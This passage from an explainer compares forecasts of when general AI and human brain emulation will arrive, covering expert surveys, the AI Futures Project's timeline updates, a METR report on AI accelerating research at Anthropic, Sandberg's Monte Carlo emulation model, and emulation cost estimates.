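People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. An 80 per cent chance that it happens at all, multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050, makes only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

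The panel's date is later than AI Impacts', even though its definition is easier to meet in two ways: it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Requiring most of the panel to agree may explain part of the difference, but who answered and how the question was asked probably explain more of it.

### The AI Futures Project and METR's report

The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By December the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the meantime. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new dates as May 2031 for automated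 coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted a serious weakness in their original method, which extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation, or whether any length would.

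On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research a year earlier.

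Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would prefer, with no human researchers, to the world's best human researchers with no AI. That is narrower than general AI, but they also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

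The argument for such early dates is that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says a naive extrapolation along these lines gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report and saw only the public version.

The feedback would stop if something other than research effort became the limit, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. METR observed no such bottleneck, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and other important evidence. The estimate also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may rise faster than the ability to do a whole job. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts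 most of METR's conclusions but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

### A model of when emulation will arrive

One detailed forecast for emulation comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. In Sandberg's model, an emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements does:

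date of emulation = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The hardware date depends on the level of detail needed, the project's budget and the price of computing. Sandberg drew the level of detail from a range centred on the ion-channel model, with a spread of about one level, and the budget from a range of $1 million to $1 billion. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within the following 30 years and succeed about a decade later. He gave neuroscience the same starting date but a much wider spread, because nobody can say how long an unsolved scientific problem will take.

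Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times, then repeated the exercise with an older set of computer prices and with a different growth curve.

| Assumed growth in computing power | Runs with no emulation | Median date in the other runs | Middle half of dates | Last requirement to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, fitted to data from 2006 | 20% | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
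| Levels off, fitted to data from 2001 | 51% | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Never levels off | None | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | Usually hardware |

The medians leave out the runs in which computers never become good enough. If we include them, half of all runs in the first row produce an emulation by about 2072. In the second row, fewer than half ever do, so emulation never becomes more likely than not. The last row has the latest date because its steady-growth curve follows the long-run average, which is slower than the growth after 2000.

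Current prices give a rough check on the hardware dates. At $30,000 each, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s, whose combined peak of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s is 300 times too slow for the ion-channel model. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed in 2020, a $1 billion project could afford the hardware to run the model in about 2047 and a $1 million project in about 2072. These dates fall on either side of Sandberg's main median, but they are probably too early because brain simulations run well below peak speed.

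Sandberg warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses. His model also assumes that the scientific problems can be solved, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that emulation is possible.

### Whether emulation or general AI will come first

People who work on emulation also expect that emulating a human brain will take decades. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, wrote in the Asimov Press essay that human brain emulation is likely "in the next few decades". The Allen Institute said much the same in May 2026, and estimated three to eight years for a fruit fly or a zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that a project to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at most. These are the opinions of a few people, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people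 in the world work directly on emulation.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. It adds that such estimates generally refer to running a brain for a few seconds, not for any useful length of time. It forecasts general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so it concludes that emulation will come later.

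The memo also argues that emulations would be poor value. It estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. At the central figure of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, running one would cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation might work up to five times faster than a person, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The author used Anthropic's Claude for many of the calculations. The chip count may be too low, because the memo also says each emulation needs three to five petabytes of memory, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

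But these are today's prices, and nobody expects an emulation yet. If computing halves in price every two and a half years, $40,000 falls to $200 in about 19 years. In many of Sandberg's runs where neuroscience arrives last, hardware is by then so cheap that $1 million pays for many emulations at once. Cheaper chips would also make other AI cheaper, so emulations could come to cost less than people but still more than other AI.

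Some people hope that AI will make emulation possible sooner, and AI programs already do much of the tracing of neurons. The memo accepts that a superintelligent AI could make tracing almost free and design better experiments, but argues that the physical work would still take time. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, preparing brain tissue takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before they destroyed a human brain. The memo estimates that this would take at least six months and probably more than a year.

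Even if AI greatly speeds up emulation, general AI would probably still come first, because the AI that could help most would already be close to general. A long international halt to AI development could reverse the order. Schons took up emulation hoping that copying human thought and behaviour would make AI safer, but says he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast.

### How past forecasts have turned out

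Recent forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that any AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the general public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase to that level was more than four fifths of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year.

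Specialists have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Long-range forecasts have a more mixed record. Moravec's date of 2010 for strong AI was too early, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed his. His median date for general AI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by that August. In November 2026 he went back to 2027 for the start of very rapid AI progress, after seeing acceleration that he had given about a 4 per cent chance. A date that moves by years in response to a single report is very uncertain, even if the latest one turns out to be right.

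Forecasts about brain simulation have tended to be too early, including Markram's forecast that a human brain would be simulated within ten years. Recent surprises in AI are therefore a reason to expect general AI sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect emulation sooner. AI companies can test a new idea within days, while emulation researchers often wait years for data.

### What the dates imply about compute

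Most of these surveys didn't ask about compute, and a late date can reflect doubts about algorithms, data, robots or regulation. AI Impacts' date of 2098 for automating every occupation can hardly reflect a lack of hardware, because machines that could do every task in 2042 would already have enough computing power to do every job.

Anyone who expects AI to automate all white-collar work before 2028 must believe that the chips available by then will be enough. Similarly, the 22.3 per cent of Cybernews respondents who said that general AI already exists must believe that existing chips are enough. The 52.4 per cent who said that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough evidently think that more compute alone won't produce it, but they could still believe that existing computers would be powerful enough once someone had the right idea.

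Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a neuroscientist who says researchers lack the computing power for emulation, "much less the scientific knowledge". Sandberg's model includes both, but which arrives last depends on the data. Hardware arrives last in 56 per cent of the successful runs in the main version, but in 32 per cent with the older computer prices.
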